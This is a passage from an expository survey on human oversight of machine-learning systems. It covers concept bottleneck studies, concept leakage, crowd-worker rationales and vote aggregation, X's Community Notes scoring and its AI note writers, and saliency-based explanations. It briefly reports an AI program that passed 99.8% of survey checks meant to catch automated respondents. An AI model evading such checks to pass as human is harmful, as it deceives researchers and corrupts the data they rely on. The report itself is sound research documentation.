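Bogani and colleagues tested whether people benefit from seeing and editing a model's concepts. They recruited participants in the United Kingdom through the online platform Prolific and analysed answers from 363 people in a study on emails and 342 in a study on birds. In the email study, participants judged whether a message was legitimate or fraudulent, and the concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request". In the bird study, participants told two species of sparrow apart using concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat".

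Each participant classified ten items without learning whether the answers were right. Bogani and colleagues chose the items so that the model was right about eight and wrong about two, so the model alone would have scored 80%. They assigned each participant to one of four levels of support. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
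| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and its concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts that participants could edit | 83% | 83% |

On emails, participants did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three kinds did not differ significantly. But on emails the model got wrong, participants who saw only the model's answer were right 55% of the time, while those who also saw the concepts (but could not edit them) were right 68% of the time. This difference only just reached statistical significance.

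Editing concepts did not significantly improve participants' accuracy on emails. Participants were more likely to change concepts the model had got wrong (22%) than those it had got right (9%), but their accuracy was about the same whether they had changed a concept in an email (82%) or not (83%). About a third of the participants who could edit never did, and leaving them out of the analysis made no difference.

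On birds, the two groups with concepts did significantly better than the group without support, while the group that saw only the answer did not. Editing also looked more useful. Participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts and only 5% of the right ones, and they were correct on 88% of the birds where they had changed a concept, compared with 79% of the others. About a third of the editing group again never edited anything. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, significantly above the 79% accuracy of participants who saw only the answer. The remaining participants did better on birds that the model got wrong (65% instead of 60%) and on those it got right (91% instead of 89%).

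This is weaker evidence for editing than it may seem, because participants who chose to edit may have been more careful or more motivated than those who did not, and careful people would probably do better anyway. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion brought no improvement on emails, so motivation is unlikely to explain everything. But care may matter more with unfamiliar birds than with familiar kinds of email. Random assignment makes it fairer to compare everyone who could edit with everyone who could only look, and those groups differed by one percentage point.

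Bogani and colleagues also excluded 38% of the bird study's participants, mostly for failing attention checks. About two thirds of those who failed were in the group without support. The people left in that group were probably unusually attentive, which would make the model's benefit look smaller than it was.

People who could edit concepts were somewhat more confident about birds than people who had no support, but not about emails. Overall trust in the model did not differ between the groups. In both studies, participants who actually edited concepts agreed less strongly that the system could outperform a novice than participants who saw only its answer. That may be sensible, since they had looked more closely at the model's mistakes.

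Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models are most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, the concepts are objective and easy to recognise, and people are willing to edit them. These recommendations are plausible, but the two studies cannot separate the effects of the first two conditions. The bird task was both less familiar and based on clearer concepts, so either could explain why concepts seemed more useful there. Bogani and colleagues also picked photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand. A model trained on ordinary data would often show its users concepts they can't verify.

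### When concept values carry hidden information

An intervention makes sense only if a concept value measures the concept it is named after. A model can predict well even when its values don't, a problem known as *leakage*. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.9 for "striped chest" on one striped species and 0.7 on another. A reader would take both values to mean that the chest is probably striped, but the predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart, even though the difference has nothing to do with stripes. If a person then confirms the stripes by setting the value to 1, the predictor loses this information and its answer may get worse.

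Skirzyński and colleagues observed this effect in a version of the robot task where an automatic image labeller had supplied the concept labels for training. The model's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% when a simulated user set all the uncertain concepts to their true values. To find the cause, they replaced each predicted value with the model's own yes/no answer, so that 0.7 became 1 and 0.2 became 0. Accuracy fell by a similar amount even though the answers stayed the same, so the model had been using the exact values and not just whether each concept was present. This failure matters in practice because automatic labelling is the usual way to avoid the cost of human labels.

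A large number of concepts makes the problem worse. Shi and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model can predict well even when its concept layer consists of random numbers. For example, suppose an ordinary model bases its answer on a number $a$ and ignores another number $b$. A concept layer could compute $a + b$ under the label "striped chest" and $a - b$ under the label "white throat". The predictor can then recover $a$ by adding the two and halving the result. The same method works with thousands of numbers, provided there are at least as many concepts as numbers. Good accuracy is therefore no evidence that the concepts match their names.

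One remedy for leakage is to allow only the concept values 0 and 1 and to train the predictor independently, on true concept labels, so that it cannot learn a hidden code. Citing earlier research, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) report in *Caption Bottleneck Models* that this makes models much more resistant to leakage but considerably less accurate. Bogani and colleagues trained their predictors this way, so leakage is unlikely to explain their results.

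Sequential training gives less protection. Chen and colleagues trained one version of their model with the encoder learning before the predictors, and treated its 73.75% accuracy on CUB as evidence that leakage did not explain their results. Training in this order prevents the answer from shaping the encoder, but the predictors still learn from the encoder's exact values, and Cagliyan and colleagues list sequentially trained models among those that leak.

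Cagliyan and colleagues propose replacing the list of concepts with text. A language model that can process images writes several captions for each picture, a program deletes the class names, and a separate classifier predicts the answer from the captions alone. They call the design leakage-free by construction because the classifier never receives the image. People can also read and edit the captions. However, a subtler form of leakage could still occur. A language model that recognises a Savannah sparrow might describe typical features of the species that the photograph does not show, and deleting the word "sparrow" would not remove those features from the caption.

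Shi and colleagues instead limit how many concepts can contribute to an answer. Their model describes the image and each possible answer in terms of the same concepts, and adds up only the few strongest matches. With about five concepts per answer, it averaged 71.08% on four datasets, 2.48 points more than the best earlier concept bottleneck model. A reader can check five concepts, and a short list can carry less hidden information. But the concept values are still continuous, and they are trained both to predict the answer and to match their names, so the limit reduces leakage but doesn't rule it out.

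An older paper, *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020), proposes a way to make the encoder itself readable. It uses tables such as medical records, where each column counts how often a code appears for a patient. A concept is a list of codes, and it is present if the patient has at least one of them. To define "anxiety", a user starts with one code, such as generalised anxiety. An algorithm then proposes codes that would improve the prediction and resemble those already accepted, and the user accepts or rejects each one. A clinician would accept the anxiety drug lorazepam but reject "other insomnia", even if adding it made the concept more predictive.

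Lage and Doshi-Velez's method closes the main route for leakage because a concept can only be 0 or 1 and anyone can read the list of features behind it. The method may also save labour, since earlier research found that judging a feature takes a fraction of the time needed to label a whole case. However, it was tested only with simulated users, and it depends on columns that already have a meaning. A single pixel in a photograph has no such meaning, so the method cannot define a concept like "striped chest" from pixels.

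Some models deliberately give the predictor extra information to make up for concepts missing from their list. When Skirzyński and colleagues omitted foot shapes from the list, a model of this kind was 85.8% accurate before any corrections, compared with 77.6% for the standard concept bottleneck model. Even after a simulated user corrected its concepts, it did not exceed the unrestricted network's 88%. Such a model is also less transparent, because people can check every value on the list and still not see everything that determined the answer.

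## Recording who judged what, and why

A model learns to recognize features such as a striped chest from people's labels, and researchers use other labels to measure how often the model is right. A label records only an answer, so if it looks wrong, nobody can tell from the label alone whether the worker misread the question, clicked at random or noticed something everyone else missed. To find out, a reader would need to know who gave the answer, what they were looking at, why they chose it and how the system combined it with other answers.

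### Asking workers for their evidence

The simplest way to record a reason is to ask for it along with the label. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, had Mechanical Turk workers judge whether 700 web pages were relevant to a search. Each search came with a short description of what the searcher wanted. The answer key came from TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems that the US standards institute NIST organises. McDonnell and colleagues compared three versions of the task:

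- In the standard version, a worker chose one of four grades, from "Definitely Not Relevant" to "Definitely Relevant".
- In the rationale version, the worker also copied two or three sentences from the page that supported the grade.
- In the two-stage version, one worker did the rationale task. Four reviewers then saw the grade and the excerpt, and each confirmed or changed the grade.

Every page received five judgments in each version. Anyone could take part, and there were no test questions. The table shows how well the judgments matched the answer key when pages are classed only as relevant or not relevant. Agreement between workers is 0 if they agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree.

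| | Standard | Rationale | Two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 65% | 80% | 85% (with one reviewer) |
| Majority of five | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| Agreement between workers | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The rationale version did better even though nobody used the excerpts to produce these figures. McDonnell and colleagues suggest that having to find evidence makes workers think harder. It also removes much of the reward for cheating, because inventing a plausible excerpt takes about as much effort as doing the task honestly.

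The 65% for a single worker looks too low, however. If five workers are each right 65% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 76% of the time, yet the actual majority was right 84% of the time. Workers usually make mistakes on the same difficult pages, which should push the majority's accuracy below 76%. The true gain for a single worker is therefore probably smaller than 15 points, and the rise from 84% to 92% for a majority of five is the more reliable figure.

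McDonnell and colleagues expected excerpts to cost more, so in a pilot study they paid ten cents for the rationale task and five for the standard one. Experienced workers needed about the same time for both, so in the main study they paid five cents for either. Workers who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without, which meant they earned a little over $6 an hour. Three judgments with excerpts were almost 90% accurate and cost 15 cents before fees, while five without excerpts cost 25 cents and were less accurate.

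Those times come from only 8% of the workers, although they supplied about half of the judgments. Newcomers took much longer at first, and their times fell more slowly on the rationale task. Since both tasks paid the same, newcomers were not paid for the extra time they spent learning it. Equal pay may also have put careless workers off the more laborious task, in which case part of the improvement in accuracy came from having more careful workers. Differences in experience do not seem to explain the improvement. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, compared inexperienced and experienced workers using the data they still had. Asking for excerpts raised accuracy from 61.5% to 74.7% in the first group and from 63% to 78.5% in the second.

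Other ways of collecting reasons have been less successful. Kutlu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which trusted annotators judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Highlighting the most important words and phrases behind each judgment doubled the time they needed. In another study, workers explained their answers in their own words. This raised accuracy, but spending the same money on extra votes raised it more. A copied excerpt is quick to provide, and a program can check that it appears on the page.

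### What an excerpt can show

In the two-stage task, the reviewers knew the first worker as "Tom". In one case, Tom graded a page "Definitely Not Relevant" to a search for dogs to adopt, but the passage he had copied advertised rescue dogs that needed a home. The reviewer assumed the grade was accidental and corrected it. Another reviewer accepted Tom's evidence but lowered his grade because the rescue organisation was in Australia and the searcher seemed to be American, although the task didn't mention a country. Without the written reasons, both cases would look like ordinary disagreements about a grade.

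The first worker was right on 78% of the 700 pages. The reviewers corrected most of the errors, raising accuracy to 96%, and introduced no new ones. Their high agreement with each other is less impressive than it looks, because they had all read the first worker's opinion.

In the pilot study, the workers agreed with each other and with one of the researchers, but not with the official TREC judgments of the same pages. With no recorded reasons to consult, the researchers studied the official judgments closely but never found out why they differed, so they abandoned that set of pages and used a different one for the main study.

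An excerpt can show that a page contains something relevant, but not that the rest of the page is irrelevant. Workers who judged pages irrelevant copied an advertisement for Adobe Flash Player or a block of placeholder Latin, and some typed "N/A". Similarly, a worker checking the claim about the city's tap water could quote a laboratory report that refutes it, but would have nothing to quote if a search turned up no evidence. Then a list of the places the worker searched would be more useful than an excerpt.

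McDonnell and colleagues also used the excerpts to filter judgments. They assumed that accurate workers tend to choose similar passages, so they discarded judgments whose excerpts resembled nobody else's. This raised the accuracy of five combined judgments from 92% to 96%. But the same filters reduced accuracy on about 25,000 further judgments that Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues collected for *Crowd vs. Expert* (2018), a result also reported in the 2020 article. The filters can't distinguish a careless worker from one who found a decisive sentence that the others overlooked.

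The excerpt also may not be what persuaded the worker. Someone can choose a grade on a first impression and then look for a sentence to justify it. Others can still use the excerpt to check whether the grade is defensible, but it is weaker evidence of how the worker chose that grade.

### From several votes to one

A majority vote gives every worker the same influence. If some are known to be more accurate, the system can give their votes more weight. When errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a worker with accuracy $p$ is the log-odds

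$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose three workers judge the water claim. The first has an accuracy of 0.9 and labels the claim false. The other two have an accuracy of 0.6 and label it not false. Their weights are

$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.20 \qquad \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

The two less accurate workers have a combined weight of about 0.81, so the first worker outvotes them and the system labels the claim false. The first vote makes "false" nine times as likely as "not false", and each opposing vote divides that ratio by 1.5. The odds are still four to one that the claim is false, a probability of 80%, so the label is sensible.

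Over many claims, a simple majority of these three workers would be right 79% of the time and the weighted vote 90% of the time. But a reader who saw only the published count, two to one for "not false", would expect the opposite verdict. Publishing the weights as well would explain the result and show that the first worker alone decides every verdict, since it would take six workers with an accuracy of 0.6 to outvote that worker.

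The system can estimate workers' accuracies from tasks with known answers, or with a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which Kashima and colleagues list as a way to estimate workers' ability without true answers. The method starts with provisional answers, such as those of a majority vote. It estimates how often each worker matches them, then weights the votes by these estimates to get better answers. It repeats both steps until the results stop changing. It estimates reliability separately for each class, because a worker may be good at recognising true claims but bad at recognising false ones.

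This method's weakness is that it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. If most of the workers believe the same rumour about the water, a worker who knows better looks unreliable and loses influence. The weights also depend on every vote, so new votes on other claims can change an old verdict. The system therefore has to keep the version of the data that produced a verdict to be able to explain it.

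A worker's approval rate, the share of their past work that requesters accepted, is not a reliable measure of how well they work. Kauffman, who organised workers on Mechanical Turk, describes mass rejections of completed work and suspensions caused by faulty algorithms. A low rate may reflect a requester's behaviour rather than the quality of the work.

In the relevance experiments, the choice of formula made little difference. On the standard task, Dawid and Skene's method was right 86% of the time and a simple majority 84%. On the rationale task, both were right 92% of the time. Asking for evidence improved the results more than weighting did. Kutlu and colleagues point out that Dawid and Skene's method assigns each worker a fixed reliability, so it can't detect when a good worker made a mistake on one page.

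### How Community Notes weighs ratings

Community Notes, the scheme in which users of X write and rate notes on posts, also gives more influence to some combinations of votes than to others. Its aim is to publish notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. For each rater $u$ and note $n$, the model predicts the rating as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and $i_u$ is how generous this rater is compared with others. The number $f_u$ is the rater's viewpoint, and $f_n$ is the note's. Their product is positive if the two match and negative if they are opposed. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the helpfulness that viewpoint and generosity do not explain. X publishes a note as helpful if $i_n$ is at least 0.40.

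Nobody asks raters about their politics. The model infers the viewpoints from the ratings by choosing the values that make this sum as small as possible, as Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, explain:

$$\sum (r_{un} - \hat{r}_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(i_u^2 + i_n^2 + \mu^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2 + f_n^2)$$

The first part measures how far the predictions are from the actual ratings $r_{un}$. The other parts penalize large values. Because the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, the model attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever it can, and $i_n$ becomes large only if raters with different viewpoints like the note.

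Two invented notes illustrate the effect. Each has 100 ratings, 80 of them "helpful" (counted as 1) and 20 "not helpful" (counted as 0). Eighty of the raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. All raters are equally generous, $\mu$ is 0.2, and the example omits the penalties to keep the arithmetic simple.

All 80 raters on one side like the first note, and all 20 on the other side reject it. The predictions must therefore satisfy

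$$0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1 \qquad 0.2 + i_n - f_n = 0$$

which gives $f_n = 0.5$ and $i_n = 0.3$. The note stays hidden. The second note pleases 80% of the raters on each side. Viewpoint explains nothing here, so $f_n$ is 0, $i_n$ is 0.6 and X publishes the note. Both notes have the same count of 80 to 20, and a reader would need the equation and the raters' viewpoints to see why only one of them appeared.

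Because X publishes the code and the data, outsiders can test whether the stated rule produces the published result. This allows much closer inspection than a published vote count does. Chuai and colleagues, for example, used the code to recalculate the scores of the notes they studied.

The rule also includes delays that aren't in the equation. According to a version of X's documentation from March 2025, every note waits at least 30 minutes to collect more ratings before X shows it as helpful. A second model predicts whether the note would soon lose that status, and can hold it back for up to 180 minutes. Its inputs include sudden bursts of ratings and how people rated other notes on the same post. This model can only delay a note, and the main model determines the note's final status.

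Even the published thresholds are easy to get wrong. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) puts the score below which a note counts as "not helpful" at −0.08, while *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) puts it at −0.05. The two papers may describe different versions of the code. Explaining an old decision requires the version that was in use when the decision was made.

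The single number for viewpoint is another simplification. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X uses only one "to avoid overfitting" (fitting the model to chance patterns in the data) and expects to add more as the data grow. One number can represent a left–right divide, but if a dispute over a war split both the left and the right, the model could count support from one side of that dispute as agreement between left and right.

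*Auditing the Auditors* reports that when a note ends up rated "not helpful", this can count against both its author and the raters who called it helpful. The penalty discourages careless ratings, but it also gives raters a reason to vote for the outcome they expect, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that a note is good.

### How many notes appear, and how many last

Chuai and colleagues examined 437,396 notes with about 35 million ratings, from late 2022 to July 2024. Only 10% of the notes reached readers, and 30.2% of those later lost their helpful status and disappeared, so about 7% of all notes appeared and stayed up. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were about health or politics, or if the post came from an influential account.

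Publishing a note changes how people rate it. Once a note appeared, it attracted many more ratings. Raters who usually agreed with its author became more supportive, and those who usually disagreed became more negative. Chuai and colleagues calculated what would have happened without this shift and concluded that the negative ratings contributed substantially to the disappearances. The data cannot show how many of the notes deserved to disappear, since some of the new critics may have spotted real mistakes.

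Other raters were following instructions. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes how an account called Shadow of Ezra posted an unfounded claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and drugs. A note refuting it reached helpful status in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and after about a day the note lost its status. The journalists found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other.

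X's waiting period and its check for bursts of ratings partly address this problem. Chuai and colleagues' data end before X added that check in March 2025, so the 30.2% comes from an older version of the system and may no longer apply. The drawback of a waiting period is that a false post can spread widely in three hours.

A note's accuracy is separate from whether raters agree on it. The paper *Community Notes* (2025) cites early evidence that notes with helpful status also tend to be accurate, at least in some subject areas. For example, Allen and colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA in 2024 that 97.5% of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. This is a good result for the notes readers see, but it does not show how many accurate notes remain hidden because one side dislikes them. *Community Notes* also points out that the algorithm cannot correct for omissions,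 since there is nothing to rate when nobody writes a note on a false post.

### AI writers and human raters

The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025) quotes X's announcement of 1 July 2025, in which X promised that AI writers would produce more notes, faster, and that people's ratings would help the writers improve. According to Bloomberg Law's *X Will Deploy AI to Write Community Notes, Expand Fact-Checking* (2025), X admits an AI writer only if its practice notes are good enough. X's developer page describes the interface as a pilot. A program can have a draft evaluated before submitting it, and can make up to 250 submission requests a day.

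The early results were mixed. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, published by Indicator, which covers online deception, compared the most active accounts. The leading AI writer had submitted 1,143 notes, of which 174 (15%) were rated helpful, while the leading human had submitted 443, of which 105 (24%) were. The AI writer produced more helpful notes, but raters had to read many more unsuccessful ones.

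Indicator considers this the main flaw of the scheme. In some months, more than 85% of notes had too few ratings for a decision, so the shortage was of raters, not writers, and more drafts only lengthen the queue. X hopes that AI writers will learn from ratings, which would partly address this criticism because raters would waste less time if more drafts succeeded.

So far, people have caught at least some of the mistakes in AI-written notes. Columbia Journalism Review found numerous notes with errors or missing context. One dated an incident to September 2025 and placed it after Donald Trump's presidency, apparently because the bot did not know he was serving a second term. In each case the journalists describe, human raters kept the note from appearing.

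The same investigation found a gap in X's labelling. X marks notes from AI writers that use its official interface, but not every automated account uses it, so a note without an AI label was not necessarily written by a person. One account outside the journalists' sample, "Hilarious Ridge Hoopoe", had produced more than 50,000 notes in a year, or about 137 a day.

Who runs the bots matters too. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* complains that a program meant to broaden participation now depends on a small group of hobbyists and researchers. People of many viewpoints still decide which notes appear, but a few developers increasingly decide which posts get a note.

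### People behind products sold as automated

Some companies have concealed human work and sold the result as AI. In April 2025, US federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Saniger had raised more than $40 million from investors by telling them that the app's AI completed purchases on any online shop without human help, except in rare cases. According to the indictment, the software completed effectively none of the purchases by itself. Hundreds of contractors, mainly in the Philippines, filled in the orders by hand.

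The US Securities and Exchange Commission described a similar gap at Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. In a settled order of January 2025, the Commission found that Presto had claimed the system eliminated human order-taking, when the vast majority of orders still needed a person to step in.

Customers of either product could not have understood its behaviour. They would have blamed a wrong order on speech recognition or a shopping algorithm, when the cause might have been a tired contractor or bad instructions. They also didn't know that strangers might be handling their orders. In both cases, however, the actual or threatened punishment under securities law was for deceiving investors, so the cases don't settle whether a company owes its ordinary users the same information.

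### Workers who pass tasks to language models

Workers also sometimes conceal their use of AI, so a requester who pays for human judgment receives a machine's. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to shorten summaries of medical research. They used a program trained to recognise machine-written text, along with records of what the workers typed and pasted, to estimate that 33 to 46% had used a language model. The sample was small, and language models are especially good at shortening text.

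Later estimates are similar. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model on a summary task. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for instance by blocking copy and paste, cut the figure by about half. When Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) asked participants on Prolific, 34% admitted to having used a language model for written survey answers. Some users probably denied it, so the true share may be higher. None of these studies covered tasks in which workers only click on a label, where a language model saves less effort.

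The usual safeguards no longer work well against this. Westwood (2025, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) built an AI program that completed surveys on its own and passed 99.8% of the questions meant to catch inattentive or automated respondents. A language model can also copy a relevant excerpt from a web page, so McDonnell and colleagues' 2016 finding that excerpts make cheating laborious probably no longer holds.

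Language models also undermine aggregation. If five workers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. If all five paste in the same answer from a language model that is also right 80% of the time, the requester pays for five votes, but the majority is still right only 80% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method would make this worse, because it would rate the five workers as highly reliable for agreeing perfectly and give them more weight than an honest worker who disagreed.

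### What documentation can repair

Researchers have proposed standard forms for describing how people produced a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and colleagues, lists questions for a dataset's creators about how they collected it, who did the work and how much they paid. *CrowdWorkSheets*, which Díaz and colleagues published in 2022, focuses on the people who supply the labels. Its questions cover how the requester worded the task, chose the workers and the platform, and dealt with disagreement.

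A useful record of how workers judged a thousand claims about tap water would contain the exact instructions, the evidence shown on the screen, each worker's separate vote and excerpt, the pay, and the rule that combined the votes. An outsider could then rerun the aggregation, as Chuai and colleagues did with Community Notes. The outsider could also find out whether a disputed verdict came from a split vote, an ambiguous instruction or one heavily weighted worker. Keeping the separate votes matters most, because nobody can recover them from the final label.

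It is easy to forget to record what workers saw on the screen. McDonnell and colleagues compared their workers' judgments with an answer key from 2009, but the stored copies of many pages displayed badly, so the workers saw the live versions from years later. To check whether the pages had changed too much, one of the researchers judged 200 of them again without seeing the official answers, and agreed with those answers 95% of the time. Without that check, changes to the pages might have explained some of the workers' apparent errors.

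Documentation can't reveal facts that the requester never knew. A requester can truthfully report hiring five people without knowing that three of them used the same language model. A form wouldn't have exposed Nate either, since a company that deceives its investors can also falsify a form. Detecting such cases takes someone with access to the work, such as an auditor who can compare the number of purchases with the contractors' working hours.

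Naming the people who did the work can also harm them. Someone who rates a political note under their own name might face harassment, which is a good reason for Community Notes to use aliases such as "zesty walnut grackle". With an alias, researchers can connect all the ratings from one account and detect patterns, but they can't tell whether the account belongs to a retired teacher, a campaign worker or a program.

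Records can also go missing. Kutlu and colleagues lost part of their data after publishing their first results, and the later comparison of experienced and inexperienced workers uses about 43% of the original judgments.

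## People describe what a model relies on and where it fails

Flock and concept bottleneck models use features or concepts that people can read. Most image classifiers lack these, and developers may want to know what an existing model relies on without rebuilding it. People can help by naming the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, or by finding the step where a larger system went wrong.

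### From highlighted pixels to a list of names

A *saliency map* highlights the pixels to which a prediction was most sensitive. It shows where those pixels are but not what about them mattered. A highlighted patch on an ambulance could matter because of its colour, its stripe or its cross, and someone has to look through many maps to find a pattern. Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, divide this work between crowd workers and statistical tests. Their method, SECA, needs a trained classifier and a sample of images:

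1. A program computes a saliency map for each image.
2. Workers see the image and its map. They draw boxes around the highlighted things and name each one with a type and its attributes, such as "cross" and "blue".
3. A program corrects the spelling and merges similar words, such as "belly" and "stomach".
4. The program builds a table with a row for each image and a column for each name, containing 1 if workers used the name for that image and 0 if they did not.
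5. Statistical tests find names that occur more often with one predicted class than with another. Users can also test combinations, such as a stripe without a flashing light.

SECA measures the strength of each link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). For one name and two predicted classes, it is

$$V = \frac{|ad - bc|}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ count the images in the first class with and without the name, and $c$ and $d$ count the same for the second class. Suppose a model labels 150 images "ambulance" and 150 "van", and workers name an orange stripe in 90 of the ambulances and 15 of the vans. Then $V$ is about 0.52.

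To test SECA, Balayn and colleagues trained classifiers on images with planted shortcuts. In one set of street photographs, every picture of one sex was stamped with the date, and every picture of the other with the date and time. A classifier could then separate men from women in its training images almost perfectly using only the stamps. SECA exposed this shortcut by ranking "hour" and "minute" highest, with a $V$ of 0.93. In another set, all the men faced the camera and all the women faced away, and the top names were hair for women and necks and cheeks for men.

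Other shortcuts came from ordinary data. Balayn and colleagues gave a network extra training on photographs of lobsters, great white sharks and a freshwater fish called the tench. SECA linked the network's shark predictions to water, its tench predictions to grass and human faces (anglers often hold tench up for the camera), and its lobster predictions to plates. Balayn and colleagues write that the original network did not rely on these backgrounds, but their results list water and a white plate for it too, so the extra training may have strengthened an existing reliance. A pedestrian classifier with no planted shortcut relied mainly on hair length, so a developer would know to collect more pictures of women with short hair and men with long hair.

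### What crowd workers add and miss

In these tests, the researchers themselves named the regions in 300 images per task. They knew which shortcuts they had planted, so the tests don't show that people who didn't know about the shortcuts would have noticed them.

Balayn and colleagues tried Mechanical Turk workers separately, giving each set of ten images to three people. Each worker took 28 minutes per set on average, so 300 images would take 42 hours of work across all workers. They give no price, but at $7.50 an hour this would cost $315 before fees.

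On the fish photographs, the names that workers gave revealed the main background shortcuts. However, only 48% of the workers' significant names matched the researchers' list, and the workers' names covered only 61% of that list. Balayn and colleagues mostly blame differences in wording. For example, workers wrote "oyster" and "shrimp" where the researchers had written "shellfish". This is plausible, because coverage rose to 100% when they compared the workers' names with broad categories, though the share of matching names rose only to 57%. Workers also used words that the researchers had not, such as "caudal fin" and "dorsal fin".

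The choice of words can change the conclusion. When the parts of a shark were named separately, each had a $V$ of about 0.65 or less, while background names reached 0.74. When the parts were merged into a single name, "shark", they reached 0.83. A reader of the detailed list might conclude that the network relied mainly on the background, while a reader of the merged list would conclude that it relied mainly on the shark.

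### Do people and networks use the same regions?

Names are most informative if the model uses parts of the image that people also recognise and consider important. *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2019) compared the parts of an image that people and models rely on. The study used 300 photographs from 50 classes, all of which three well-known networks classified correctly, and divided each photograph into 50 segments. Five workers per photograph, paid $7.50 an hour, saw the name of the object and clicked on the segments that helped them identify it, most important first. A method called SHAP scored how much each segment contributed to each network's prediction.

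Other workers then played a game in which they tried to name the object in a photograph as its segments appeared one at a time, in order of importance for people or for one of the networks. Five workers played each photograph in each of the four orders, for a total of 6,000 games. The table shows how many of a network's five most important segments people had also chosen, for easy and difficult photographs, and how many photographs the players recognised.

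| Order of segments | Top five also chosen by people (easy / difficult) | Recognised within five segments | Recognised in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 33 | 217 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 87% / 81% | 62 | 222 |
| Inception-V3 | 89% / 83% | 21 | 236 |
| VGG19 | 43% / 44% | 16 | 244 |

All three networks were right about every photograph, yet people had chosen fewer than half of VGG19's top segments. People chose about 18 of the 50 segments on average, so randomly selected segments would match theirs about 36% of the time. The other two networks mostly used the same segments as people but ranked them differently. Their rank correlation with people was at most 0.31, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

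The segments people chose were not the best clues either. Players recognised almost twice as many photographs within five segments when they followed Inception-ResNet-V2's order instead of people's. For a picture of women in kimonos, people had selected the garments, while the networks also picked faces and hands. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may use more of the surroundings than they realise. But the first group of workers did not know that anyone would guess from their selections, and might have chosen differently if they had. VGG19's high total may come from the scoring method, which ranked nearly all of that network's segments. The method ranked fewer segments for the other two networks, and the rest appeared in random order.

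This mismatch is a problem for methods that explain a model in human words. Balayn and colleagues found that seven of the ten strongest names were the same for Inception-V3 and VGG16, a close relative of VGG19. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the corresponding networks differed greatly in how much they used the same regions as people. The two studies are only loosely comparable because they used different tasks and highlighting methods. Still, people could give the name "face" to what two networks detect even if one responds to the outline of the head and the other to skin texture.

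### When the name is not the reason

Workers can only name what they recognise, and saliency maps influence what they look for. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants described the features they thought mattered to a classifier. When they saw saliency maps, 83.9% of the features they mentioned were things a map can highlight, such as fur patterns, a significantly larger share than without maps. General properties such as blur and lighting made up a smaller share. If a classifier relied on blur, workers who saw its maps would probably name whatever object the maps highlighted.

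The display can also make judging harder. A pilot for *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (2024) found that the usual red highlighting could hide the content that workers had to judge. The project asked two workers only whether the highlighted region was relevant, and it used their answer if they agreed. Answering yes or no is easier than drawing boxes and choosing words, but the developer cannot learn from a "no" what the model used instead.

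The map may also be misleading. In SECA's test with stamps showing dates and city names, "coat" passed the significance test because coats often appeared next to the stamps. Its $V$ was 0.19, and Balayn and colleagues recommend caution with values below 0.2.

People can also be confident and wrong about what a model relies on, even when it relies much more on one thing than another. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) used networks trained on pictures with captions written into them, and established separately that the networks relied much more on the picture than on the caption. Mechanical Turk workers looked at saliency maps and judged which of the two mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. These results are for older networks and saliency methods.

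Developers can test a description of what a model relies on by changing the thing described and seeing whether the predictions change. For example, a developer who suspects that a classifier relies on time stamps can remove them and run the classifier again. If the predictions stay the same, the description was probably wrong.

### Repairing one component at a time

When a system consists of several models that each pass their output to the next, people can correct one model's output and see whether the final result improves. This resembles an intervention in a concept bottleneck model, except that people correct the output of a whole component.

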